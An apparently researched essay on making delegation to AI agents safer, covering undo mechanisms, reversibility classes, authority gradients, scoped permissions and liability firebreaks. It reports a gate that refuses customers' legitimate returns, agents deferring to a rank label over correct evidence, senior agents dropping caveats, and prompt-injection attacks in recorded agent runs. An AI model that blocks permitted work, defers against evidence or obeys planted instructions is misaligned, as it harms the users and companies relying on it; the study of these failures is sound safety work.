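| Response to the change | Quality, from 1 to 5 | Completed steps discarded | Tokens, in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77.1 |
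| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Undo from the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Undo nothing, but follow the new request | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |

The rule matched a full restart on quality, within the margin of error, and discarded far less work, but it used more tokens. Much of the saving in work came from the test's design. The change always arrived just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible step and contradicted that step, so the rule usually had only one step to undo. In a separate test with a mock model, where the change came after all such steps, the rule discarded 2.1 steps, compared with 7.67 for a restart.

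Quality depended on reversibility. The rule scored 3.70 when every tool was reversible and 2.92 when only a quarter were. But an agent that undid nothing and just followed the new request got the same two scores. It did slightly better than the rule when half the tools were reversible, and clearly worse only when three quarters were. On a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the user. These results support the claim that irreversible steps limit what an agent can do later, but they give much less support to the claim that undoing steps produces a better result. The tools were simulated, so the results don't show how often a real cancellation would fail.

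### Searching for an undo before acting

An agent could also look for a way to undo an action before taking it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) describes a gate that checks each call that would change something and blocks it unless the gate can find a sequence of steps to reverse the change.

The search uses two sources of information. One is a hand-written description of every tool, stating which other tool reverses it, at what loss and under what conditions. The other is the current state of the database. For a proposed series of calls, the gate starts with the last, looks up an undo for each, and checks whether the conditions hold. Each undo step gets a score:

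| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | w |
| The action is reversible under a condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly compensates for it | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here w is the confidence of the person who wrote the description, and both w and the loss lie between 0 and 1. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate blocks anything below 0.80. Suppose the writer is 95% confident that a cancellation works and rates the cancellation fee as a loss of 0.1. The step scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and passes. If the sequence also includes an email, the whole sequence scores zero.

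The score makes uncertainty and loss interchangeable. An undo that is certain to work but has a loss of 0.15 scores 0.85, and so does an undo with no loss that the describer is only 85% sure will work. If the loss is a fee, a company could budget for it, but the uncertain undo might fail completely. The gate also never runs the undo or simulates the state after the action. Kang and colleagues describe the sequence as a structural hypothesis, not a proof that recovery will succeed.

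They tested the gate on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, using six models, most of them small, across three kinds of business. The rewards below run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Airline, without and with the gate | Retail, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351, 0.462 | 0.213, 0.113 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291, 0.473 | 0.047, 0.076 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.277, 0.387 | 0.168, 0.135 |
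| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370, 0.478 | 0.101, 0.076 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527, 0.453 | 0.455, 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660, 0.541 | 0.383, 0.173 |

With the telecoms jobs included, the gate improved the average reward in eight of 18 combinations. On airline jobs, it helped the four weaker models and hurt the two stronger ones. In retail, it most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered items. Customers may well want these, and the fact that they can't be undone is no reason to refuse them.

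Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues let the gate accept only exact reversals. The airline has none, so this version refused almost every change, yet it gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full search. A weak model that makes many wrong changes can apparently do better by making fewer changes, regardless of which ones the gate stops. The experiment also can't show that the gate stopped the right changes, because the reward doesn't measure prevented harm and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless.

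### Can anyone tell beforehand?

Both methods rely on someone having classified the tools correctly. A mistake can be expensive, because a company delegates more freely when it believes it can undo an agent's actions. A company that deletes the old records immediately, wrongly believing it can restore them, ends up $30 worse off on average than if it had checked first.

Zhai and colleagues treat a task's reversibility as known before execution, because it follows from the list of tools. Waghmare and Sufi partly disagree. Their paper, dated November 2026, proposes five levels called Reversibility Classes, and an action's class depends on the particular call, the environment and who is acting.

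| Level | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact prior state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
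| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone |

Exact restoration has three requirements:

1. A complete record of the prior state exists.
2. Whoever acted can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet the first requirement but not the others. Under the second requirement, a deletion with a perfect backup counts as R3 if only the database administrator can restore the data. For the deletion to count as R1, the agent would need access to the backup. The company can limit that access so that the agent can restore data from the backup but not change it.

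The third requirement puts messages to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the stored copy, because restoring the company's data from a backup doesn't change what a reader now knows. Zhai and colleagues instead class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. The two schemes therefore lead to opposite advice about the support agent's emails, and the better class again depends on the worst error an email might contain.

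Software assigns the levels by fixed rules. It gives R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise, which is the reverse of the assumption in RAC. A company can lower a call to R1 by arranging to save the prior state, but only if the software receives confirmation of the save before the agent acts. If the save fails, the call returns to its original level. The software doesn't make the backup itself and can't check whether it is complete.

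### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They classed 333 tools as R0, meaning they have no effect. Of the other 203, only 31 were R1, and 115 were R4. If these labels are roughly right, few existing tools give an agent a complete undo, and a company that wants one will often have to build it.

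MCP tools can already carry hints about whether they are read-only, destructive or in contact with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these hints with their own labels for 481 tools, and 118 differed. The hints implied a higher level in 85 cases and a lower one in 33. Ten tools with a read-only hint were labeled R4 in the draft. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because the hints can't express compensation. Since the labels were drafts written with AI help, a difference doesn't show whether the hint or the label was wrong.

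A review of the labels by Sufi, a coauthor, gives more reason for caution. He rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. Of the 31 tools labeled R1 in the draft, he rated one R1 and the other 30 higher. R1 matters most to the case for building an undo, because it is the only level at which the suggested policy lets an agent change something without asking or having an approved budget. The review shows that someone who knows the definitions can easily disagree with the labels, partly over who may perform a recovery and whether an outsider might see the change. But it was neither blind nor independent, so 75 out of 148 is not an accuracy rate.

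Waghmare and Sufi then applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of these runs, somebody had planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and the analysts could link 29 of these successes to a particular action. The guard would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simple rule requiring approval before every change would have caught 18 of them.

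All 11 extra cases came from the guard's rule that once an agent has read any data, a request to an outside web page is a possible leak, because the request itself can carry data out. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web requests as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 too. The rule addresses the worry of Hsu and colleagues that a series of harmless steps can add up to a dangerous one, but it has little to do with undoing actions.

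The guard did not reduce the number of pauses either. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have paused for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. Waghmare and Sufi also simulated saving the old version of a file before an agent added to it, which comes closest to testing whether being able to undo actions lets an agent work with fewer interruptions. This removed only one request from the ordinary runs and 14 from the attacked ones. These jobs involved few file edits, so a programming agent might benefit much more.

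### What happened when the undo ran

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what undos restored. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the experimenters then tried to remove the agent's change. The results were the same for all four versions of the test file.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge the versions |
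|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

The snapshot restored the file to its original state, as intended. In a similar case, an agent created a database table and a colleague added a row to the table. Deleting the table restored the database to its earlier state but also deleted the colleague's row. A test that compares only the states before and after would count both as successful recoveries. A company whose support agent hides 50 records on Monday therefore shouldn't restore Sunday's entire database on Friday, because it would lose all the orders placed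 since then.

Another example came from Git, which many programmers use to keep versions of their code. Saving a version, called a commit, was labelled R1 in the draft because a standard command undoes it. The command worked for ordinary commits, but when the agent committed in the middle of merging two lines of work, it restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was under way. When a colleague had committed something after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the current version of the project and left the agent's in place.

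A tool's name is not enough to decide its level, even for an action as ordinary as closing a browser tab. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost text from a more elaborate editor. These were small, deliberately chosen tests, so they don't show how often undos fail in general.

Agents that write their own undo steps have similar difficulties. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model make 600 changes to the settings, tools and other software around an agent, and write the steps to reverse each one. Of the 478 changes that worked, 197 failed the recovery checks, mostly because the set of available undo operations was limited. With a larger set and up to four attempts, the model repaired 180 of them.

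Testing an undo from more starting states makes predictions of whether it will work more reliable, but fewer recoveries are approved. In Sah and colleagues' follow-up on 300 new tasks, moving from two test states to 20 cut observed false approvals from 16.8% to zero, and the share of tasks with an approved recovery from 49.7% to 35%. When the state could be saved directly, a simpler method worked better, which was to restore a snapshot of only what the agent had changed. Snapshots recovered all 300 tasks when later changes affected something else and 159 when they affected the same thing, compared with 243 and 131 for the model's own undos.

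Delegation chains make recovery even harder because several agents may be working on the same data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that rolling back one agent's work may require coordination with the others. If another agent has already merged the records and a third has emailed the customers, the matching agent can't undo those steps by withdrawing its list of duplicates. An orchestrator would need to know which later steps relied on the list.

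### What an undo can and can't cover

The ability to undo an action can make delegation safer when the affected state is private, someone notices the error while the old state still exists, and someone with the authority to restore it can do so without erasing later work. Hiding the duplicate records for 30 days can meet these conditions. The company can test this beforehand by hiding a few records, letting a colleague edit others, and restoring only the hidden ones. If the test succeeds, the company has good reason to let the agent continue without asking about each record.

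Payments and other changes to outside systems are harder to undo because the company doesn't control the recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works provided any way to roll back. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If a billing record later proves wrong, the company can find the refunds that depended on it and compensate those customers.

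An agent can't take back a message that someone has read or a secret it has disclosed. A company can replace a leaked password to limit further damage, but it can't replace a customer's leaked medical history. The software should show users which effects it can't undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate ordinary computer programs, describes an undo screen that marks these effects so that users don't mistake a partial rollback for a complete one.

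Delegating a task can disclose information irreversibly, even when the task itself seems fully reversible. If the support agent sends customer records to another company's agent to find duplicates, it can discard the resulting list and cancel the contract, but the other company has still seen the records. The support agent therefore has to protect the records before the hand-off, for example by sending only the email addresses and dates of birth needed for matching. When an agent emails customers, a fixed template with blanks for the name and the amount would leave little room for it to reveal anything else.

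## Whether steeper authority makes irreversible tasks safer

If a company can't make a step reversible, it has to control who may take it and on whose instructions. Tomašev and colleagues recommend steeper authority gradients (bigger gaps in authority between delegator and delegatee) for irreversible tasks, but they don't define "steeper". They also describe the authority gradient as a cause of errors. In aviation, where the term comes from, large differences in rank, skill and experience can stop a crew from communicating. By that reasoning, a steeper gradient could make an irreversible mistake more likely.

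### Evidence from cockpits and hospitals

Tomašev and colleagues credit the term to a 1992 paper by Alkov and others on helicopter accidents in the US Navy and Marine Corps. The term is probably older. In a question on a pilots' forum titled *Trans-cockpit authority gradient*, AnttiK (2023) traces it to Elwin Edwards in 1975 or 1988.

In December 1978, an airliner ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its crew was busy with a landing-gear fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain for not responding properly to his crew's remarks about fuel. It also found that his two colleagues had either failed to grasp the danger or not communicated their concern effectively. The Board considered this a recurring breakdown in cockpit management and teamwork.

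Airlines and air forces responded with crew resource management, which trains captains to listen and junior crew members to speak up. The US Navy began this formal training at all Navy and Marine Corps helicopter training units in 1987, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

Tomašev and colleagues cite Cosby and Croskerry (2004), among others, for the claim that a significant share of medical errors comes from how senior practitioners supervise. They give no figure, but they explain that a senior doctor may overestimate what a junior one knows and give instructions that leave too much out, or the junior doctor may see a problem and not mention it.

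An authority gradient can also be too shallow, so that nobody is clearly in command. AnttiK gives the example of a 1990 runway collision at Detroit, where the captain and first officer had very unusually reversed roles.

AI agents can have a similar problem. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three agents with conflicting cultural norms plan a festival together over ten rounds. A fourth agent summarised their positions and scored their agreement from 0 to 10. In three runs, only one group scored above 8, and it didn't stay there. When the fourth agent could also suggest compromises, all three groups ended between 9 and 10. It couldn't impose a decision, so these groups needed someone to coordinate them, which doesn't require a steep authority gradient.

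The aviation evidence is limited because investigators study crashes and don't count the flights on which a captain's firm order prevented one. The evidence supports letting junior crew members object, but it doesn't show that they should share command. Crew resource management leaves the captain in charge.

Tomašev and colleagues expect language models to be reluctant to object, even though models have no careers to protect. Training can make models sycophantic (too ready to agree) and biased towards following instructions. Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking about them. For current AI systems, they argue, this zone includes nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. A misunderstanding can then pass along a delegation chain without any agent questioning it. The researchers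 want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to query. For example, an agent told to "delete these 460 records" should ask before deleting a record that shows an order from yesterday, even though the request breaks no rule.

### What "steeper" could mean

For the deletion of duplicate customer records, "steeper" could refer to any of four changes.

| Change | In the deletion |
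|---|---|
| Less discretion for the delegatee | The agent deletes the records on a list and doesn't choose them |
| Narrower permissions | The agent can delete only those records, and only for ten minutes |
| More sign-off above | Someone senior approves the list before the agent starts |
| Less freedom to object | The agent must delete every record on the list, even one that looks wrong |

Aviation found that steep authority is dangerous when subordinates lose the freedom to object. A first officer who may not change course alone can still tell the captain that the fuel is low. Similarly, a company can limit an agent's discretion and permissions and require approval from above, while still letting the agent refuse a deletion that looks wrong.

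An agent can object to a mistake only if it has enough information to notice it. If the deleting agent sees only record numbers, it can't notice yesterday's order. If its instruction leaves out the purpose, it won't know that a record with no duplicate shouldn't be on the list. So the company should restrict what the agent can change more tightly than what it can read, and should explain why it wants the records deleted. Wider read access conflicts with sending an outside agent as little customer data as possible. To avoid this, the company can have the outside agent only match records, and have its own agent, with access to the order history, check the list and delete the records.

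### Narrowing permissions without silencing anyone

An agent can use a standing permission at any time, while a just-in-time permission covers one task and then lapses. Under Tomašev and colleagues' rule for standing permissions, the support agent could keep a standing permission to read customer records, but would get permission to delete them only when it has an approved list.

Just-in-time permissions limit how long a confused or hijacked agent can do damage. But an agent can empty a database in ten seconds, so the permission also has to specify which records the agent can act on.

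Permission attenuation means that an agent delegating a sub-task passes on only those of its own permissions that the sub-task needs. The support agent might be able to read, edit and delete records, but the matching agent needs to read only two fields, so it should get nothing else. If the matching agent delegates to a third agent, it can't pass on permission to delete records, because it doesn't have that permission itself.

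Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a way to enforce such limits. They object that OAuth, the standard that many applications use to act on a user's behalf, relies on tokens whose contents stay fixed once issued. Their system instead keeps a live graph of who has delegated what to whom, and consults it whenever an agent asks for access. An agent can open a resource only if two conditions hold:

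1. A chain of delegations connects the agent to a human who may open the resource.
2. The agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the resource belongs.

In their example, a user called Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent's session covers the engineering department. The agent can view an engineering folder that Bob can view. If the hour runs out or someone ends the session, one condition fails and the agent loses access.

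They distinguish six types of delegation, which a company could apply to the deletion as follows.

| Type | What it allows | For the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent can do whatever the delegator can | Unsuitable |
| Scoped | The agent gets a subset of the delegator's permissions | Delete the 460 listed records |
| Conditional | The permission holds only under stated conditions | Only if someone has tested the backup |
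| Temporal | The permission holds for a limited time | Ten minutes |
| Depth-bounded | The agent can pass the permission on at most K times | K = 0, so it must do the deletion itself |
| Group (n-of-m) | A set number of people must authorise the delegation | Two of three managers |

None of these limits restricts what the agent can say. It could still flag a record and leave it alone.

Some of the protections need more work before a company could rely on them. Ibrahim and Li prove results about their core model and measure its speed on synthetic data, but they only sketch the depth-bounded and group types. Their system also can't determine whether one permission is narrower than another, so each organisation has to define that. If permission to edit a record includes permission to blank every field, an agent without permission to delete could still destroy the data.

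In one sketch of group delegation, the system checks the approvals before it admits the delegation, not before each action. If two managers let an agent "clean up customer records this week", every deletion that week would count as authorised. The managers should therefore approve one list of records to delete at a time, with a permission that covers only that list.

### When a manager can send work back

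Requiring more sign-off from above often means letting a managing agent reject work. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested the effect of this power alone. Teams of five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote business reports on gaming laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. In the hierarchical teams, the manager could reject an agent's work and require a revision, at most twice per report, while in the flat teams the manager could only comment.

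Each kind of team wrote one report for each of 43 laptops, 86 in all. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3, and the two teams for a given laptop had the same models in the same roles. The same five models also rated the reports from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
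| Tokens per report | 49,370 | 74,781 |

The flat teams also scored slightly higher for clarity. The differences in quality are small, and people may not notice them. When two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team wrote which, they chose the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 cases where they had a preference.

The hierarchical writers' first drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports. After the manager demanded changes, the typical writer kept 88% of the draft and added words like "may" and "could". In the 11 runs where the manager never used its power, the hierarchical reports scored no worse than the flat teams' reports. The agents faced no penalty for ignoring the manager, so their compliance came from how the models respond to instructions. Some of the added caution may have been justified, because a count of hedging words doesn't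 separate honest uncertainty from evasion.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's power to send work back is worth having when the manager can verify something, and harmful when it can only offer an opinion. Their results give some support to the claim about opinions but don't test the claim about verification, because 85 of the 86 reports already stated every specification correctly and the managers had almost no such errors to catch.

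The experiment's warning applies to ordering revisions, not to refusing permission. If a manager keeps returning the list of duplicates with vague complaints, the matching agent may add or drop pairs just to satisfy the manager. If the manager instead refuses to approve the deletion, the records stay in place. The manager could also limit revision requests to problems that someone can check, such as two records listed as duplicates that have different dates of birth.

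### When a label outweighs the evidence

Huang and colleagues tested deference directly in a simulated medical pipeline, where five agents handled a patient's case in turn. One added risk scores, and another applied the clinical guidelines and recommended the correct treatment. A third played a senior clinician with strong biases and recommended the wrong treatment. An auditor then checked for dangers such as allergies and incorrect doses, and a summariser issued the final plan.

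The experimenters changed only the instructions to the auditor and the summariser. One version described the senior clinician as highly experienced, while noting that authorities can be wrong. The other didn't mention the clinician's experience.

| Instructions | Runs that ended with the wrong treatment |
|---|---|
| No mention of experience | 0 of 10 |
| Clinician described as highly experienced | 10 of 10 |

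In both versions, the clinician gave the same bad advice and the correct recommendation was available. Huang and colleagues call the failure deterministic, which is too strong for ten runs. A pipeline that fails 75% of the time would still fail all ten runs about one time in 18. The auditor also had instructions to check procedure and not to add its own clinical reasoning, which limited its independence. Even so, a few words about rank reversed the outcome despite a warning in the same prompt.

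Something similar can happen between an orchestrator and its sub-agents. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that orchestrators often act on risky advice from a sub-agent that looks trustworthy, even when another sub-agent contradicts it.

Agents can defer just as persistently to their original instructions. Huang and colleagues told a team of trading agents that protecting the user's money took priority over following the user's strategy, which was never to sell. Over the following rounds, they sent the agents news that made the strategy look worse and worse. In four of the six runs with this strategy, the agents never sold, even though they were allowed to and their first goal gave them a reason to. Agents that are free to object may still not do so.

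A company can easily stop telling agents each other's rank. An agent reviewing a list of records before they are deleted needs the evidence for each match, but it doesn't need to know that "the senior data agent" produced the list.

### What senior agents do with their juniors' reports

Sign-off by a senior agent also fails if that agent doesn't weigh what it receives. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in three senior roles based on real institutions. Over 12,392 episodes, the study changed the material the senior agent received and recorded how its decision changed.

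| Senior role | What the agent received | Failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference chair | Three vague reviews against one detailed review | Followed the vague majority | 48% of decisions, from 20% to 71% by model |
| Judge | One lawyer's false statement about procedure, with the correct record available | Repeated the falsehood as fact | 2.9% of rulings |
| Committee chair | Witnesses' claims, each with two stated limitations | Cited the claim without either limitation | 47% of cited claims, from 20% to 65% by model |

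The two chairs' rates come from prompts that gave only the role and the task. The judges' rate also includes prompts that listed the judge's duties.

The judges' result is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that they checked the record. They may have remembered these Supreme Court cases from training, and many rulings avoided the falsehood without pointing it out. The judges named and rejected the error in only 9% of rulings when they had no list of duties, and in 25% when they had one. A manager reading a ruling that didn't mention the error wouldn't learn that one of the lawyers had supplied bad information.

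The figure of up to 71% for following the majority overstates the effect of the reviews. The vague majority always argued against the real conference's decision, and models that saw only the paper disagreed with that decision 31% of the time anyway. The chairs followed the vague majority 48% of the time on average, so the reviews added about 17 percentage points. They added nothing for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. Prompting the chairs not to count votes lowered the average rate to 28%, but also made them less likely to follow a well-argued majority.

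Adding another level of sign-off changed very little. In the conference task, one agent made a recommendation and a more senior one made the final decision. The two agreed in 933 of 944 cases. When the senior agent was told to override recommendations that merely counted votes, they still agreed in 891 of 939. Some agreement is natural, since both agents read the same paper and reviews, but a second approver of this kind is unlikely to catch many of the first one's mistakes.

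The lost limitations matter most for an irreversible task. Suppose the matching agent reports that two records probably belong to one customer but might be a father and son. If the orchestrator's summary drops the second half of that sentence, whoever approves the deletion never sees the objection. The matching agent was free to speak, and it did. (The exact rate is uncertain, because three human readers of a sample put the loss at anywhere from 14% to 85%.)

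Xie and colleagues didn't test a group without a hierarchy, so they can't say whether a flat group would have done better. Flat groups can fail too. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, seven agents that relied on popular sources outnumbered three that checked specialist ones, and the summarising agent accepted a false news story in six of ten runs.

### One party to authorise, many to stop

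These results favour letting only a few parties authorise an irreversible action but letting anyone who sees a reason for concern stop it.

Suppose three reviewers look at a proposed deletion. Each approves a wrong deletion 20% of the time and objects to a correct one 5% of the time, independently of the others. The company's error rates depend heavily on how it combines their answers.

| Rule | Wrong deletions that go ahead | Correct deletions held up |
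|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three can authorise | 48.8% | 0.01% |
| One named reviewer decides | 20% | 5% |
| Two of the three must authorise | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| One authorises, and either of the others can stop it | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Letting anyone authorise a deletion is clearly dangerous. Letting anyone stop one prevents nearly all the mistakes but causes many needless delays, so the case for it is strongest when nobody can undo the deletion. Suppose 2% of proposed deletions are wrong, a wrong deletion costs 1,000 dollars without a backup, and someone can correctly resolve a needless stop for 5 dollars. For every 1,000 proposed deletions, the two-of-three rule costs about 2,120 dollars in losses and delays, while letting anyone stop a deletion costs about 860. With a backup and good monitoring, which reduced the expected loss to 69 dollars in the earlier example, the two-of-three rule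 costs about 180 dollars and letting anyone stop a deletion costs about 710.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes, but the experiments suggest they may not. If all three miss the same 20% of wrong deletions, those deletions go ahead under every rule. A company should therefore look for reviewers with different evidence or models, and each should record a decision before seeing anyone else's.

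The experiments also suggest that the power to stop a task shouldn't depend on persuading a superior. In Huang and colleagues' medical pipeline, the correct recommendation reached the final agent but made no difference. In Xie and colleagues' committee task, the warning often disappeared on the way up. It would be safer for the database to block the deletion of any record with an open objection. The authorising party could clear the objection after reading it in its original words and giving a reason. That party would still make the final decision, but it couldn't overlook the objection.

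This arrangement has two serious problems. A hijacked agent could halt the work by objecting to everything, so the company needs to be able to suspend an agent's right to stop an action. Stopping an action can also do permanent harm, for example if it delays cutting off an intruder who is copying customer data. For such emergencies, the company could authorise a limited response in advance, such as disconnecting one server, and let an agent carry it out even if another agent objects.

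There is little direct evidence for the whole arrangement. Agachan and colleagues tested the power to order revisions, Huang and colleagues tested the effect of a label, and Xie and colleagues tested how senior agents use reports. None of these experiments gave a junior agent the power to block an action or compared a reversible task with an irreversible one.

A test on deletions would settle more. Experimenters could put some live customer records on a list of supposed duplicates and give the list to teams of agents working on a copy of a database. Some teams would have narrow permissions and others broad ones, and within each group half the deleting agents could block a deletion. Only some teams would have a working backup, and the agents would know whether their team had one. The experimenters would count the live customer records permanently lost, the needless stops and the time taken.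 If the agents with the power to block rarely used it, or used it no more often when there was no backup, the case for giving it to them would be much weaker.

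## Whether liability firebreaks protect the person who delegated

Some wrong deletions will get past every reviewer, and in a long delegation chain it can be hard to say who should bear the loss. Tomašev and colleagues describe a user whose assistant passes a task to one agent, which passes part of it to another, until the user has no reasonable way to audit the agent that does the work. They call this an accountability vacuum. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that better software for connecting agents won't solve this. Existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

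Tomašev and colleagues want the parties to write liability firebreaks into their contracts in advance. If an agent reaches a firebreak and doesn't stop to ask the human for new authority, it takes on "full, non-transitive liability" for everything downstream, which in effect insures the user against any sub-agent's failure.

The same paper also describes an ordinary chain of recourse. If A delegates to B and B to C, A has no contract with C. When C's mistake causes a loss, A claims from B under their agreement, and B claims from C under theirs. Tomašev and colleagues say that each agent is responsible for the whole task it accepted and can't escape liability by blaming a subcontractor. But they also derive liability from the contracts, so a claimant can recover only as much as the contract allows and the other party can pay.

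### Following a loss up the chain

In a hypothetical case, a company hires agent A, run by an outside provider, to clean up its customer records. A passes the deletions to agent B, which passes them to agent C. C deletes live records that have no backup, which costs the company $10,000. C's operator has posted a $500 bond and has no other money. B's contract with A limits B's liability to $2,000, which B's operator can pay. Under A's contract with the company, A has to pass on only what it recovers from its subcontractors.

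Without a firebreak, B's operator collects 500 dollars from C's operator, adds 1,500 of its own and pays A's operator 2,000. The company receives that 2,000 and bears the remaining 8,000 dollars of the loss. With a firebreak at A, where A has accepted liability, A's operator owes the company 10,000 dollars however little it recovers from B's operator.

| Situation | Company receives | Company bears | A's operator bears | B's operator bears | C's operator bears |
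|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No firebreak | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Firebreak, A's operator has 50,000 dollars | 10,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Firebreak, A's operator has 1,000 dollars | 3,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Firebreak, A's operator has nothing | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 500 |

The company gets all its money back only if A's operator can find 8,000 dollars of its own, from savings or insurance. If the operator has nothing, the firebreak makes no difference. (The table assumes that A's operator has no other creditors. In a bankruptcy, the company might have to share even the 2,000 dollars that came from B.)

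The firebreak would also make little difference if A's contract already covered the whole loss. It helps when the contract covers less, and it means the company doesn't have to prove which of three agents made the mistake.

"Non-transitive" is ambiguous in a way that affects who pays. In the table, A's operator can still claim from B's after compensating the company, as an insurer usually can. The term could also mean that liability stops at A. B's and C's operators would then pay nothing, and the company could collect only what A's operator has. If that is 1,000 dollars, the company would get less than it would without a firebreak. Whoever drafts the contract should therefore state that A's operator keeps its claims against B's.

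A firebreak at A doesn't protect the company if it runs A itself, as it runs the support agent in the earlier examples, because A's guarantee would be the company's promise to itself. The first useful place for a firebreak is then B, the first agent that somebody else operates.

### If the agent asks instead

Suppose A stops before handing off the task and tells the company that B will handle the deletions and that there is no backup. If the company refuses, it keeps its records. If it agrees and C then deletes the wrong ones, Tomašev and colleagues don't say who is liable for the loss. A's operator will presumably argue that the company accepted the risk.

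Such an argument might resemble a case from the guide to likely disputes in the first version of AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents. In that case, a shopping agent picks blue shoes instead of red, and the user approves the cart without noticing. The key evidence is the cart the user signed, which shows the blue shoes. In a dispute about the deletion, the company's approval could count against it in the same way. The company would be safer with a term saying that approval gives A authority to proceed but doesn't excuse careless work by B or C.

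A's operator will tend to choose the cheaper option. If the chance of a wrong deletion is 2%, accepting liability costs A's operator an average of 0.02 × $8,000 = $160, after what it recovers from B. Asking costs it almost nothing, so it would probably ask, unless it could charge for the guarantee or the company insisted on one. For a reversible task with an expected loss of a few cents, it might accept liability to avoid the delay. A firebreak could therefore produce more requests for approval on irreversible tasks without a special rule. But this works only if A's operator has something to lose, because an operator with no money risks nothing by accepting liability.

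### A spending limit doesn't limit harm

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AP2 could help implement firebreaks. Google developed the protocol and contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). It relies on mandates, signed authorisations that an agent shows to merchants and payment companies. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* distinguishes open mandates, which set conditions such as a budget before the agent has chosen anything, from closed mandates, which authorise a particular purchase. Merchants and payment companies must use ordinary code to check the purchase against the conditions, so enforcing the budget doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

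Suppose the company signs an open mandate for 2,000 dollars, and A hires B for 300. The signatures are valid and the price is within the budget, so every check passes. C then deletes the records. The company has spent 300 dollars and lost another 10,000. The mandate limited what A could spend, but it didn't cover deleting records, which isn't a payment. If B had offered to do the work for free, A wouldn't have needed a mandate, and the company would still have lost its data.

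Tomašev and colleagues call the mandate a ceiling on financial loss, which is right for the task's budget. They also point out that AP2 can't verify the quality of the work, hold payment until somebody has checked it, or claw back a payment. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, leaves out both the details of resolving disputes and delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it doesn't cover a chain from A to B to C.

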